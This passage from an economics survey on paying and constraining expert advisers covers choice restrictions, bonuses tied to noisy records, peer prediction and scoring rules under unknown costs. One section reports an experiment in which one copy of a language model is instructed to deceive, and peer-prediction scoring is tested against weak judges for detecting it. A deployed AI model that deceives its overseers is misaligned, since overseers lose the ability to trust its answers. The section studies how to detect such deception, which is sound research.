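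The restriction can still backfire if success is too costly. Suppose that finding the truth with probability e costs the agent 30e². If the principal can choose freely, he settles on a 42% chance of success, and she loses 14.6 on average. If she can choose only 0 or 1, he raises his chance to 83%, and she loses 8.3. But if the cost is 50e², the restriction raises his chance only from 25% to 50%, and her average loss rises from 18.8 to 25, because he fails half the time and each failure leaves her guessing blindly between two extremes. In this example, the restriction helps only if the multiplier on e² is below 37.5.

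The principal can also penalise middle choices without forbidding them. Szalay works out the best set of permitted actions for an agent who is extremely averse to income risk, and the best payments for a risk-neutral one.

### Which choices to remove when the agent is biased

An agent who leans towards high numbers has a different safe choice from the principal's. Ball and Gao (2024), in *Benefiting from Bias*, find the best set of choices to allow such an agent, who can again spend effort on an experiment that either reveals the state or fails. If his bias is small, the principal should cap how high he can go and also rule out a range of decisions around the one he would favour without any information. The cap limits the effect of his bias when he learns that the state is high, and the excluded range makes staying uninformed worse for him.

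They also find that, for a range of cost functions, the principal prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. Suppose the agent in the example aims for x + 0.1 instead of x. Without information, he wants 0.6 and the principal wants 0.5. If she bans everything between 0.4 and 0.8, he is indifferent between the two edges, and raising the upper edge slightly makes him pick 0.4. An uninformed agent then loses 4 more than he would with a free choice, while the principal loses 26, 1 more than she would with her best uninformed choice. To impose the same penalty on an unbiased agent, she would have to lose 29 each time he failed to get information.

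But she loses 0.5 on average each time the biased agent succeeds, because he picks 0.1 when the truth is 0. When the truth is 1, he would like to pick 1.1 but can't. A small bias is therefore useful when studies often fail, since the punishment then often harms her too.

When the bias is larger, the best cap may be so low that it excludes the decision the agent would most like to take if he learned nothing, and then no gap is needed. Ball and Gao show that a cap like this, with no gap, is best if the bias is large enough and each further increase in the reward raises the agent's effort by less. They also give an example where information is very hard to acquire and the principal permits one decision above the cap that both sides consider too high in every state. The agent takes it only if he learns that the state is very high, because he then prefers it to the decisions under the cap. This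 gives him more reason to find out whether the state is very high.

### Agents who want to keep their jobs

Liu, in *Constraining to Motivate*, considers officials who care about how their choices look. An official chooses the status quo, a moderate reform or a radical reform. Some officials share the principal's aims, while others want as little change as possible. The principal sees which policy the official chose and must decide whether to keep him before she knows how it turned out. She can't commit to a rule in advance, so she keeps officials whose choice suggests that they share her aims.

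Suppose the policies are 0 (the status quo), 1 and 3 (radical reform), and their probabilities of being right are 20%, 60% and 20%. An official who shares her aims loses the square of his distance from the right policy, and keeping his job is worth 2 to him. With all three policies available, he picks 1 without studying and keeps his job. A study would help him only if radical reform were right, when it would reduce his loss by 4, so it is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Learning that the status quo is right is useless to him, because if he chose it he would look like an official who resists change and lose his job. If he didn't care about the job, the study would be worth 1.0.

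Suppose the principal now removes the status quo, which nobody was choosing. Officials who resist change now choose the moderate reform, so the principal can credibly dismiss anyone who picks it and keep only those who pick the radical reform. An official who learns that the radical reform is right then saves 4 and keeps a job worth 2, so the study is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If the study costs 0.9, he does it only if the principal has removed the status quo.

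Removing the moderate option can also work, for a similar reason. Removing the radical option never works, because it leaves the official with his safe choice and takes away the policy for which information is most useful. In Szalay's model the restriction makes uninformed decisions worse, while in Liu's it changes what each choice reveals about the person choosing. This is why removing an extreme can help in one model but not in the other.

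Removing the status quo makes it possible for officials to study but doesn't ensure that they will. If everyone expects them to pick the moderate reform without studying, the principal learns nothing from that choice and has no reason to dismiss them, so the old outcome can persist. Liu finds that, with these three policies, removing the status quo leaves the principal no worse off in either case, but with more policies available that depends on further conditions.

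Liu's officials want to show that they have the right aims, but concern for reputation has a different effect when experts want to show that they know something. In another of his essays, Zermeño Vallés studies experts who may be charlatans with no information, and a principal who judges them by the report and the result. The principal too rarely makes the decision she would have made without advice, because recommending the obvious choice is poor evidence that an expert knows something.

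### When restriction doesn't help

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, seems to contradict Szalay. He asks which changes to a person's options make every possible study at least as valuable to her, whatever her prior. A change does this if and only if the new curve of her expected payoff against her belief, minus the old one, is convex. Removing an option that was best at some beliefs can't do this unless every other option that was ever best is removed too. With a finite number of options, the result is nearly the same even if the prior is fixed in advance.

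The budget example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the prior is 80% in favour of x = 1, and the only study available is right 70% of the time and costs 1. The study moves the agent's belief to about 90% or 63%, depending on what he finds. If he can choose any number, he adjusts his choice slightly to fit the finding, which is worth 1.7 to him, so he runs the study. If he can choose only 0 or 1, he picks 1 whatever he finds, so the study is worthless to him. The principal's loss is then 20, compared with 14.3 if she had let him choose any number.

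Whitmeyer attributes the difference to what the principal knows. In Szalay's model, she knows the agent's prior and his study technology, and the actions form a continuous range, so she can tailor the restriction to the case. Whitmeyer considers a change that has to work for any prior and any study, but any restriction discourages some study. A principal who doesn't know what the agent could learn, or what he initially believed, is closer to Whitmeyer's case.

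The principal may do better by adding options. An extra option makes all information at least as valuable as before if it replaces only one existing option over some range of beliefs. In Whitmeyer's example, a doctor whose patient has hurt his hand can do nothing or put on a cast. If the insurer also covers surgery, which is right only when the doctor is confident of a displaced fracture, she has more reason to investigate. If it instead covers a cautious course of exercises, she may prescribe them whenever she is unsure, and then evidence that shifts her belief only slightly is useless to her.

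*Optimally Biased Expertise* gives a simpler reason not to restrict the agent. Each action in its model is right in exactly one state and worth nothing in the others, so there is no safe compromise to remove. If the principal banned the action most likely to be right, the agent would study the others more closely, but she would lose out whenever the banned action was right. The paper proves that leaving all the actions available is always at least as good. The restriction in the budget example works because it removes a safe compromise, 0.5, that is never the right answer.

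The paper suggests choosing a different agent instead. The agent can design any study he likes, and he studies more if he is less certain at the start. With two states, a principal who thinks one of them is 70% likely does best to hire someone who thinks it is about 60% likely. He studies more than someone who shares her opinion, but he still leans the same way, so he doesn't neglect the state she thinks is more likely. Unlike a bonus, this costs her nothing, but she has to be able to tell what he believes before she hires him.

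### Keeping the right to step in

*Delegation of learning from multiple sources of information* (Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova, 2025) shows that a principal can lose by keeping the right to stop the agent and decide for herself. In the model, the agent slightly prefers decision a, which is right in state A, and the principal slightly prefers b, which is right in state B. He has two sources of information, one that can prove A and one that can prove B, and she can see which one he is using and what he finds. There are no payments, and the only drawback of learning is delay.

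Left to himself, the expert looks for evidence against whatever he thinks more likely. If he thinks B is more likely, he searches for proof of A, and the longer he fails to find it, the more he believes B. Eventually he stops searching and chooses b. The principal would like him to stop sooner. Suppose the discount rate is 1 and each side gets an extra 0.1 from its favourite decision. She would then stop when the probability of A fell to about 28%, while he would continue until it fell to about 24%.

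She can avoid this extra delay by keeping the right to step in. But the expert knows that if he searches for proof of A and finds none, she will step in and choose b. He can avoid this by looking for proof of B instead, since a failed search for B makes A more likely. Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova find that her threat to step in can worsen his choice of source when their preferences are close, and that in that case, for some priors, she does better to give up the right. When their preferences are far enough apart, the threat doesn't change what he studies, so she should keep the right.

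This depends on her having no other way to influence which source he uses. If she could pay him to study the right one, or forbid the other, she could keep the option of stopping him without this side effect.

The same issue affects studies that a principal commissions herself. In Jain and Roy (2026), *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, headquarters can order a public study of demand before it asks a regional manager about local conditions. The manager knows these conditions, but she wants more capacity than headquarters does, especially when demand is strong, so good news about demand makes her advice less credible. If headquarters hasn't committed to how it will use her advice, the best study in one of the paper's examples is partly blurred, and the manager can then send four distinct messages after one result and two after the other. If headquarters has committed to a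 rule that turns her advice into a decision, the best policy in the same example is to order no study. So a principal should decide how she will use the advice before she decides what to study.

### Choosing what to bind

A principal can decide what to commit to by working through these questions in order:

1. **Will she learn the outcome whatever she decides, and can she base pay on it?** If so, she should bind the payment and leave her decision free. In the example this earns the investor 17.5, and a promise about the decision would add nothing.
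2. **Does one of the decisions hide the outcome?** Then she should compare a flat sum for that recommendation with a trial or a pilot. She needs to know what a trial would lose, and how much she can credibly promise to pay if the agent's warning turns out to be right.
3. **Is it impossible to pay for results, and does the agent care about the decision?** Then she should consider letting him decide, and work out what each study is worth to him with and without the safe choice. If removing it would change his mind, she should remove the smallest range that does so, and check that he would still take the job.
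4. **Is the safe choice ever the right answer?** If every option is right in some state and there is no compromise between them, she should leave the options alone and look for an agent who is less sure of the answer. She should also leave them alone if she doesn't know his prior or what he is able to study.
5. **What else does the agent want?** If he has a small bias, the gap belongs around his favourite uninformed choice, with a cap on the side he leans towards. If he is worried about his job, she should look for the choice that lets him keep it without studying, and then for a restriction that makes that choice unsafe. If she can't pay him and their preferences are close, she should consider giving up the right to interrupt.
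6. **How tempted will she be to break the commitment?** If only the prospect of future work holds her to it, the earlier formula for the discount factor applies, with the temptation in place of the largest payment.

For the investor who sees the outcome only if she invests, the last question can reverse the ranking. The lottery with a 10% trial earns her 13.5, but she could gain 305 by breaking it, so she needs a discount factor of at least 0.96 to keep her promise. The flat-sum contract for the quick check requires only 0.71, because she can save at most the bonus of 20 by breaking it. With a pilot, she could gain 30.5 by breaking the contract, and the required discount factor is 0.69. A pilot is therefore both more profitable than the flat sum and easier to commit to. If she can't run one and nobody else will enforce the lottery, she may have to settle for the flat sum and a profit of 8.

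## Paying when the truth is seen only partly or never

A match bonus requires a record of the outcome. If the investor learns the outcome only when she invests, a trial or pilot can supply that record, as the previous section explained. But a trial won't help if the truth takes ten years to come out or is never established. She may then have only a record that is sometimes wrong, related evidence such as early sales, or other analysts' reports.

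She can test how useful her evidence is on old projects whose outcome eventually became clear, by counting how often each reading occurred among the successes and among the failures. If the evidence usually matches the true outcome, she can base a match bonus on it and allow for the errors. If it measures something else, she has to work out which states she can tell apart with it. If every reading is as common among failures as among successes, she can't base pay on the evidence and can only compare reports with each other.

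### When the record is sometimes wrong

Suppose the record is wrong 20% of the time, whatever the truth and whatever the analyst reported. A report based on the thorough check then matches the record with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and one based on the quick check with probability 0.62. The thorough check raises the analyst's chance of a bonus by 0.12 over the quick one, so the investor must offer a bonus of 5 / 0.12, or 41.7, up from 25. Her average payment rises to 30.8 and her profit falls from 17.5 to 9.2.

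With a bonus of 41.7, a correct report earns the analyst 33.3 on average and a wrong one earns him 8.3. The gap is still 25, so his incentives haven't changed, but she now pays him an extra 8.3 on average whatever he does. If he could pay her 8.3 whenever his report and the record disagreed, a bonus of 33.3 would be enough, and the errors in the record would cost her nothing. They cost her money only because limited liability rules out such payments from him.

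If the record is wrong with probability ε, the bonuses are 25 / (1 − 2ε) for the thorough check and 10 / (1 − 2ε) for the quick one.

| Record wrong | Bonus, thorough check | Profit | Bonus, quick check | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 25 | 17.5 | 10 | 13 |
| 10% | 31.25 | 14.4 | 12.5 | 11.75 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 9.2 | 16.7 | 9.7 |
| 30% | 62.5 | −1.25 | 25 | 5.5 |
| 40% | 125 | −32.5 | 50 | −7 |

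At a 20% error rate, the investor does slightly better by buying the quick check, which becomes the better choice once the rate passes 18.75%. Above about 36%, neither check is worth buying. Underestimating the error rate can also lose her money. If she offers 41.7 and the record is wrong 30% of the time, the analyst makes the quick check, and the investor pays 24.2 on average for information worth 20.

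An unreliable record also makes her promise harder to believe. If she pays only because of the prospect of future work, the discount factor she needs for the thorough check rises from 0.59 to 0.82.

### When the feedback is a number

In Shao and Fang's second model, the principal never sees the state. She acts on the report and sees a noisy result, such as the value of her portfolio some months later:

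X = v(r, ω) + noise

Here v(r, ω) is the average value of acting on report r in state ω. The agent can either learn the truth for certain at a fixed cost or learn nothing. Shao and Fang propose a contract that pays a fixed bonus if X falls close to v(r, r), the expected result if the report is true, and nothing otherwise. They use a linear program to set the bonus for each report.

Suppose the investor can bet for or against a project. Her result is 100 if the report is right and −100 if it is wrong, plus noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and fairly long tails. The noise averages 100 in absolute value. The analyst can learn the truth for 10. If the investor could see the truth, a match bonus of 20 would be enough.

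| She pays if the result is within | Bonus | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of the target | 42 | 26.7 |
| 50 | 62 | 24.4 |
| 20 | 130 | 23.5 |
| 10 | 245 | 23.3 |

A narrower window is cheaper on average because a result very close to 100 is 7.4 times as likely after a right report as after a wrong one, while results well below 100 are weaker evidence. But the analyst earns the bonus less often with a narrow window, so each bonus has to be larger. Shao and Fang prove that, for a large enough cap B on the bonus, the principal's loss compared with the best contract that induces honest reports is at most a constant divided by B.

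In this example the investor could do even better by simply paying 46.3 whenever the result is at least 100. This costs her 23.1 on average, while the cost with narrow windows approaches that figure but never reaches it. She needs a window when a wrong report can lead to a better result than a right one, for instance when a project that the analyst called mediocre turns out to be a great success.

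The guarantee requires that the result of acting on each report depends on the state, so it doesn't cover an investor who stays out after a negative report. The main proof also excludes normally distributed noise, because with such noise very extreme results are even better evidence than results near the target. Shao and Fang prove a separate bound for that case, which shrinks as the noise gets smaller.

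Their simulations used five equally likely states, a randomly generated table of values, and three levels each of Laplace and normal noise. As the cap grew, the principal's payoff approached its theoretical upper limit. In one Laplace setting, the contract could leave her worse off than paying nothing, so their algorithm checks for this and offers no payment when it happens. The simulations assume the agent always finds his best response, so they test the approximation but provide little evidence about how people would behave.

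Shao and Fang also show that the cheapest contract may reward a lie. In two of the four states in their example, the principal earns the same from either of two reports. Inducing honesty in every state costs her 1.67 on average, but a contract under which the agent gives the second report in both of these states costs 1.59. The earlier result that she can stick to honest rules does not carry over, because the feedback now depends on what she does with the report. To turn the lie into an honest report, she would have to commit to acting on "state 1" as though the agent had said "state 2". Shao and Fang prove that the problem disappears if a true report is worth sufficiently more to her than any false one.

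### Evidence that is only related to the state

A firm that hires a consultant to predict a product's long-term profits can't wait years to pay him, but it will soon have data on sales and customer satisfaction. In *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, Zizhe Xia asks which studies a principal can get an agent to carry out by tying his pay to evidence like this. The agent can choose any study, and his pay can depend only on his report and the evidence.

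With two states, the investor can buy any study the agent is able to do, provided the evidence is at all informative, but the price may far exceed what the information is worth. If her record were wrong 49% of the time, she would need a bonus of 1,250 to buy the thorough check, and would pay 635 on average for information worth 40.

With more states, some studies may be impossible to buy at any price. Suppose a product can be a flop, a modest seller or a hit, and the chance of high early sales is 20%, 50% and 80% respectively. Because 50% is halfway between 20% and 80%, the consultant's expected pay for a given report if the product is a modest seller is halfway between what it would be for a flop and for a hit. This holds whatever the firm pays for each combination of report and sales. Now suppose flops and hits are equally likely, and the firm wants to know only whether the product will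 be a modest seller or one of the extremes. The consultant expects the same pay for a given report in either case, so he gains nothing by finding out which is true.

In general, Xia shows that the principal can buy every feasible study if no state's pattern of evidence can be reproduced by combining the patterns of the other states. (In matrix terms, the table of probabilities, with a row for each state, has full row rank.) She therefore needs at least as many possible readings as there are states. Recording sales as low, medium or high might help the firm, but even giving each state its own most likely reading isn't enough, as this adaptation of one of Xia's examples shows:

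| State | Low sales | Medium sales | High sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flop | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| Modest seller | 29% | 41% | 29% |
| Hit | 0% | 41% | 59% |

The middle row is still the average of the other two. If medium sales were more common for modest sellers than for the extremes, the firm could buy any study.

When the evidence does not meet this condition, the principal may still be able to buy some studies. Whether she can buy a given study depends on how the agent's cost changes as he moves his beliefs in different directions. His pay has to rise by as much as his cost does, and her evidence allows only certain patterns of pay.

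### Choosing between two sources of evidence

Suppose the investor can base pay on one of two early indicators. A panel of customers gives a good verdict on 70% of projects that will succeed and 30% of those that will fail. For a trade review, the figures are 50% and 20%. Neither indicator is better for every decision. A good review raises the chance of success to 71%, while a good panel verdict raises it to 70%, so someone who acts only when the chance is above 70.5% could use the review but not the panel.

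For paying an expert, Xia proves that a source with these panel figures is always cheaper than one with these review figures, whatever study the principal wants and whatever it costs the agent. The comparison uses two likelihood ratios:

- ℓ₁ = P(good verdict | failure) / P(good verdict | success)
- ℓ₂ = P(bad verdict | failure) / P(bad verdict | success)

With two states and two possible readings, one source is always at least as cheap as another if and only if ℓ₂ − ℓ₁ and 1/ℓ₁ − 1/ℓ₂ are both at least as large for the first source as for the second. Both differences are 1.90 for the panel, compared with 1.20 and 1.875 for the review, so the panel is always at least as cheap.

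These differences measure how much incentive the principal gets for her money. Because the source is noisy, she can't avoid sometimes paying the agent for a wrong report. For each unit he expects to collect by wrongly predicting failure, ℓ₂ − ℓ₁ is the extra he can expect to earn for being right when the project fails. The other difference measures the same thing for predictions of success.

If the investor uses the panel to buy the quick check, she pays 25 whenever the report and the verdict agree, which averages 14.5 and leaves her 5.5. To buy the review, she has to pay 43.3 when both are good and 23.3 when both are bad, which averages 17.2 and leaves her only 2.8.

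### Paying analysts for agreeing

If there is no evidence at all, the investor can hire a second analyst and pay both a bonus when they agree. Two analysts who make independent thorough checks agree 82% of the time. If one makes the quick check instead, they agree 66% of the time, so a bonus of 5 / 0.16 = 31.25 is just enough to keep each analyst thorough. This is the same bonus as in the earlier table for a record that is wrong 10% of the time, because a thorough colleague is also wrong 10% of the time.

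The arrangement costs her 25.6 for each analyst, or 51.25 in total, for information worth 40. The second report doesn't improve her decision here, since a disagreement returns her to even odds. She can save money by giving the second analyst only one project in ten, chosen at random, without telling the first analyst which. She then pays the first analyst 312.5 for agreement on those projects and nothing on the rest. The total cost falls to 28.2 per project, which leaves her 11.8.

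But both analysts could say "success" every time and collect every bonus without doing any work. With a second analyst on every project, that is worth 31.25 to each of them, compared with 18.6 after costs if both are thorough. Neither would want to deviate, because a different answer would lose him the bonus. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium. In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction, the idea of paying people according to how well their reports predict other people's. Uninformative equilibria have been a problem for it ever since.

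### Paying only for agreement beyond chance

The main remedy uses several tasks. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, consider online workers who label images or students who grade each other's assignments. In its simplest version, their mechanism scores an analyst like this:

1. Take a project that both analysts judged, and give him 1 point if they agree.
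2. Take one project that only he judged and another that only his colleague judged, and subtract 1 point if those two reports are the same.

Analysts who always say "success" agree on different projects as often as on the same one, so they score 0.

| What both analysts do | Agree on the same project | Agree on different projects | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "success" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
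| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Quick check | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| Thorough check | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |

At 31.25 a point, a thorough analyst with a thorough colleague earns 10 on average and nets 3. His score on a single project can be −1, however, and he can't pay the investor. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to every score, which raises the average payment to 41.25. Honest work then nets 34.25 and saying "success" nets 31.25, so blind agreement no longer pays better, but each report costs the investor 15.6 more than under the simple bonus for agreeing. She could avoid most of this by settling up only after, say, fifty projects and treating a negative total as zero. Two thorough analysts would almost never have a negative total, so she could drop the added point and pay little more than 10 a report. (Paying by the batch would save her money in the same way if she could see the outcomes.)

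Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays the agents more. Doing no work is still an equilibrium, because an analyst whose colleague guesses scores 0 on average whatever he does. They show that this equilibrium essentially disappears if there is even a tiny chance that a trusted person who reports accurately is also judging each task. But the payments may have to be very large. If the colleague is trusted and thorough only one time in ten and guesses otherwise, the investor must pay ten times as much per point to get the thorough check.

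The proofs rely on several assumptions:

- Each task has two possible answers, and an agent who works is right at least half the time.
- Agents don't know whom they are paired with, so they can't collude.
- The pairs have enough separate tasks to measure blind agreement.
- The agents' errors are independent once the truth is given.

The tasks must also be reasonably uncertain. If nine projects in ten succeed, honest analysts' reports often match even when they are about different projects, so the investor has to pay 86.8 per point.

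Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) introduces a mechanism called Correlated Agreement, which handles more than two answers. No equilibrium pays more than honest reporting, and equilibria in which agents skip the work pay strictly less. If the designer doesn't know in advance how the answers are correlated, they can estimate it from many tasks, but the guarantee is then only approximate. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) reduces the number of tasks needed to a constant, and notes that with several tasks the agents don't have to share the same prior. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), little was then known about exactly when a strictly truthful mechanism of this kind can exist.

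### A test on language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tried peer prediction on language models. The participants answer a question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. An answer that leaves the expert's estimate unchanged scores zero, which has much the same effect as subtracting blind agreement.

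In the training experiment, the participants were four copies of a model with 8 billion parameters, one of which was instructed to deceive, and the expert was a model with 0.135 billion. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subject areas, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They first trained the larger model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, and then on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The second round recovered most of the lost accuracy and did better than training on the ratings of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

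They also tested how well the scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. Models used as judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. Peer prediction took 20 to 80 hours on graphics processors for the full set of questions, compared with 10 to 30 for an ordinary judge.

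This is good evidence that comparing answers can expose a lone liar whom a weak judge would miss, but much weaker evidence about a group that lies together. In the training experiment, only one copy in four had instructions to deceive, so answers that agreed with the others were mostly true, and the main theorems don't cover collusion. The experiments also tested honesty rather than effort, since the participants didn't have to work to find the answer.

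### Signs that the reports follow the wrong thing

The assumption of independent errors is the one most likely to fail in practice. Suppose both analysts ignore the project and say "success" whenever its sponsor is famous, which is true of half the projects. They agree on every shared project but on only half the pairs of different projects, so they score 0.5, compared with 0.32 for thorough work. At 31.25 a point, before any added constant, they each earn 15.6 for no effort instead of netting 3. The multi-task score removes the gain from always giving the same answer, but it still rewards agreement that comes from a shared shortcut rather than from both analysts seeing the truth.

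Too much agreement is therefore a warning sign. Two thorough analysts working independently would agree on all of twenty projects only about 2% of the time. If a pair does, the investor should compare their reports with any outcomes that have since become known, or plant cases whose answers she knows (see the section on monitors). High agreement with low accuracy means the analysts are copying each other or following the same cue.

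A single analyst can do something similar with noisy feedback. Xia assumes that the agent can learn about the evidence only by learning about the state, but if the investor's record is a review by a known critic, the analyst may find it easier to ask the critic than to study the project. At the bonus of 41.7, the thorough check nets him 23.8, so he would rather learn the critic's verdict in advance if he can do so for less than 17.8. He then collects the bonus every time but is right about the project only 80% of the time. His reports are worth 30 to the investor and cost her 41.7.

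From the payments alone, he looks like an unusually good analyst. The investor can catch him because he matches the record too often. The record is wrong 20% of the time, so an analyst who studies only the project can't match it on more than 80% of projects in the long run, even if he is never wrong. A thorough analyst would match it on at least 19 of 20 projects only about 2% of the time. To make his approach harder, the investor can publish a list of possible sources before he starts and have an independent party draw one at random after he reports.

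## Setting terms when the agent's costs, methods or attitude to risk are unknown

The bonus of 25 is right only if the thorough check costs the analyst exactly 5 more than the quick one, and the investor will rarely know the difference. If it costs him 5.5 more, he makes the quick check and she keeps 2.5 instead of 17.5. If it costs him only 4 more, she could have bought the same work with a bonus of 20 and kept 22. *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures* (2014) calls this kind of problem adverse selection. Adverse selection arises before the deal, because the principal can't tell whether an agent is describing his abilities truthfully, while moral hazard arises afterwards.

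She can offer terms that work for every analyst she might plausibly face, which requires only a list of possibilities. She can offer several sets of terms and let the analyst choose, which also requires some idea of how common each possibility is. Or she can hire him repeatedly and adjust the terms as she sees how he responds, which requires a long run of similar projects.

### Terms that are safe in the worst case

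If the investor is unsure only about costs, she can pay more. Suppose the thorough check costs between 4 and 6 more than the quick one. A bonus of 30 is enough to get the thorough check at any cost in that range. She then pays 27 on average and keeps 13. She would also keep 13 by offering a bonus of 10 for the quick check, so she should settle for that if the extra cost could be above 6.

It is harder to allow for not knowing what the analyst believes or could find out, because this affects the shape of the rule as well as its size. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, study this case. (The paper later appeared as *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge*, the source of the earlier example of a teacher paying student graders.) Their principal has a list of possible studies, each with a prior and a set of posteriors. She chooses the curve of expected pay, G, that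 makes the least valuable study on the list as valuable to the agent as possible:

max over G of min over studies [average of G at the posteriors − G at the prior]

This max-min problem doesn't include costs, but solving it also helps when they are unknown, because every agent on the list will work if his cost is below the smallest value.

The principal also needs a limit on payments. Without one, she could make every study as valuable as she liked. Chen and Yu require an honest agent's average pay to be between 0 and 1 at every belief. Li and colleagues apply that range to each payment, which is stricter. Under Chen and Yu's limit, an agent may have to pay the principal when his report turns out to be wrong.

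If the list contains only one study, the best curve is again a V with its bottom at the prior, but it now reaches 1 at both ends. A V that suits one analyst may be useless for another. Suppose the analyst is either a pessimist, who starts with a belief of 0.3 and moves to 0.1 or 0.5 after the study, or an optimist, who starts at 0.7 and moves to 0.5 or 0.9. For each type, the two results are equally likely.

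| Curve | Value of study to the pessimist | Value of study to the optimist |
|---|---|---|
| V with its bottom at 0.3 | 0.48 | 0 |
| V with its bottom at 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Flat from 0.3 to 0.7, rising to 1 at both ends | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The V at 0.5 fails because each analyst's beliefs stay on one straight arm of it. The flat-bottomed curve is the best one for this list. It lets the analyst report "likely to fail", "likely to succeed" or "can't tell". A confident report earns him 1 if it is right and costs him 2.33 if it is wrong, and "can't tell" pays nothing. If the analyst has limited liability, the investor has to add 2.33 to every payment, so the analyst gets 2.33 for saying that he can't tell.

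For any finite list, Chen and Yu find a best curve with a linear program. The unknowns are the curve's height and slope at each prior and posterior on the list. The constraints keep the heights between 0 and 1. They also keep the curve convex by requiring that the line through each point, with the slope chosen there, not pass above the curve at any other point on the list.

With two states and a fixed list of studies, the quadratic rule is never the only best choice, but Chen and Yu prove that it becomes the only best smooth rule as the list grows to include weaker and weaker studies. When a study moves the agent's belief only slightly, its value to him is about half the curvature of G at his prior, multiplied by the variance of the movement. If the principal knows only that this variance is above some small number, the worst case is an agent whose prior lies where G has the least curvature.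 The quadratic rule gives G the same curvature everywhere, and any other smooth G with at least that much curvature everywhere would go outside the limits.

The logarithmic rule, which pays according to the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the actual outcome, is best for a forecaster who learns by sampling. Suppose he has tossed a coin n times, starting with no idea of its bias, and now puts the chance of heads at p. One more toss will change his estimate with a variance of p(1 − p)/(n + 3)². This variance is smaller if the coin seems lopsided, so the curve of his expected pay against p has to bend more near 0 and 1 to keep him tossing. Under the logarithmic rule, its curvature is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which exactly offsets the smaller variance. After 97 tosses, another toss is worth about 72 millionths of the maximum average pay to him, unless p is extremely close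 to 0 or 1. Under the quadratic rule, it is worth 100 millionths if p is 0.5, but only 19 if p is 0.05.

For more than two possible outcomes, Chen and Yu show only that the logarithmic rule beats rules that are smooth right up to certainty, including the quadratic rule. The logarithmic rule is also hard to use with an agent who can't pay. If he rules out an outcome that then happens, his loss is unlimited, so adding a fixed amount to every payment can't keep them all above zero.

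All these guarantees are about the least responsive agent on the list, and securing them can be expensive when the agent is an ordinary one. In the original example, the quadratic rule leaves the investor almost no profit from the thorough check.

### Letting the agent choose from a menu

Li and colleagues report that Hartline and co-authors (2021) followed up their work with a model in which the agent can choose any level of effort and only he knows how costly effort is for him. In this model, the principal gains by offering several V-shaped scoring rules, and agents with different costs choose different ones.

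The following example shows why agents with different costs should get different terms. Suppose the analyst can reach any accuracy q at a cost of 100(q − 1/2)² if he is fast and 200(q − 1/2)² if he is slow. He knows which he is, but the investor thinks the two are equally likely. He can afford to pay a fee before he starts.

| Terms | Who takes them | Fee | Match bonus | Accuracy | Investor's profit | Analyst's rent |
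|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single contract | Fast | 44.5 | 75 | 87.5% | 16.4 | 7.0 |
| Best single contract | Slow | 44.5 | 75 | 68.75% | 11.7 | 0 |
| Menu | Fast | 71.9 | 100 | 100% | 21.9 | 3.1 |
| Menu | Slow | 28.1 | 50 | 62.5% | 9.4 | 0 |

The menu raises the investor's average profit from 14.1 to 15.6. The fast analyst can raise his accuracy with less effort, so a larger bonus is worth more to him and he is willing to pay a larger fee for it. The slow analyst would lose 9.4 on those terms.

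The investor gives the slow analyst weak terms. If she knew he was slow, she would offer him a bonus of 100 too, and he would reach 75% accuracy. But the fast analyst could then pose as slow and pay the lower fee. To prevent this, she accepts less accuracy from the slow analyst and leaves the fast one a rent of 3.1. If she could tell them apart, she would make 18.75 on average.

*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) describes the usual trade-off. A menu fits the terms more closely to each agent, but separating the agents has a cost. A single contract avoids that cost but gives some agents the wrong terms. In the paper's setting, statistical testing, a menu can leave both sides better off. In the example, however, the fast analyst would prefer the single contract.

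Separating fast analysts from slow ones this way depends on the fees. If the analyst can't pay a fee, he will take the larger bonus whether he is fast or slow. The investor would then have to add a flat sum to the smaller bonus to get anyone to choose it, which may well cost her more than she gains.

The investor should also decide when the analyst has to choose from the menu. If he chooses after his study, the menu amounts to a single proper scoring rule, as Papireddygari and Waggoner showed. In the example, choosing afterwards would work just as well, because each analyst knows in advance how confident he will be. But if the same study can produce either strong or weak evidence, an analyst who chooses afterwards will pay the large fee only when his evidence is strong. The investor can prevent this by making him choose before he starts, when he knows his costs but not his findings.

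### An agent who dislikes risk

So far the analyst has cared only about his average pay. Liu and Saona show how the quadratic rule can fail if he also dislikes risk. Suppose the investor pays 100[1 − (r − x)²] for report r and outcome x, and the analyst believes that success is 75% likely. If he reports 0.75, he gets 93.75 after a success and 43.75 after a failure, an average of 81.25. If he reports 0.5, he gets 75 whatever happens. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers the certain 75.

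Liu and Saona assume exponential utility, under which the analyst values a sum z at −e^(−θz), and a higher θ means more risk aversion. He prefers reporting 0.5 to telling the truth once θ passes about 0.023. At that level of risk aversion, he would accept a certain 26 in place of an even chance of winning 100. He would do better still by reporting about 0.63. Someone half as risk averse would report about 0.67, so even mild risk aversion distorts the reports.

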